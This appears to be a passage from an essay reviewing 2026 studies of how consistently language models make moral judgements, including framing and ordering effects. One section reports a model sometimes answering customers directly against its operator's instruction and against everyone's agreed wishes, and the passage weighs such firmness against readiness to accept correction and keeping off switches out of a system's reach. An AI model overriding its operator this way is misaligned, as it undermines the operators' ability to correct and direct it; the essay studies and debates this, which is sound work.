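The claim that machines lack moral intelligence needs revising. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. When three leading models wrote ordinary analyses, they scored 68% to 72% against these lists. When asked to write such lists themselves, the models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. They also raised many relevant points that the philosophers had missed. But a small model with 3 billion weights captured 81%, so the task hardly separates strong models from weak ones. The task also only involves listing considerations, which is easier than weighing them.

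Models are much less reliable when they have to choose. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models in three invented jobs, each with a dilemma that had two defensible answers. Rewording a dilemma without changing anything morally relevant changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one job.

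Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which violation was worse in many pairs of moral violations. A consistent judge who thinks A is worse than B and B is worse than C should also think A is worse than C. The models' choices fitted some single ranking in 36 of 60 sets of pairs, but followed one decisively in only eight. Presenting the two violations in reverse order changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. When the researchers averaged all of a model's answers, four of the five models seemed to have a stable ranking, so a test that reported only averages would have hidden the inconsistency.

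People also change their answers when the order or framing changes, so these results do not show that models are worse. Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, which can change their conclusions, and Libert and colleagues used only three scenarios. The answer also depends on how competence is defined. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current models lack competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A system that guards its own values must at least apply them consistently, and the models in these tests did not.

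Consistency can also make a model harder to correct. In one of Libert and colleagues' scenarios, a financial company told its agent to refer customers to the online privacy policy, but a customer wanted a direct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently preferred to answer directly. In some versions, the company's lawyers then reported errors in the agent's documents and the customer asked to read the policy online instead, but Claude sometimes still answered directly. In the versions where everyone agreed on what the agent should do, Claude did it about 72% of the time. GPT-5.4 did it every time, although its choices were unstable when the right answer was unclear.

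Someone who wants systems to guard their own values might prefer Claude's firmness, while van de Poel's argument supports GPT-5.4's readiness to accept correction. That readiness is valuable only if the people correcting the model deserve to be obeyed. A model that accepted every instruction would not protect against a dishonest operator, which is a good reason to want the model to have some moral judgement in addition to external permissions.

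OpenAI's approach combines the two. It relies more on alignment once a model leaves the isolated research environment, because the model then has to work with real people and data, but OpenAI keeps monitoring the model. Similarly, the tax office could let its detector reject updates that widen the gap between groups, but keep that check, the stored versions and the off switch where the detector cannot change them.
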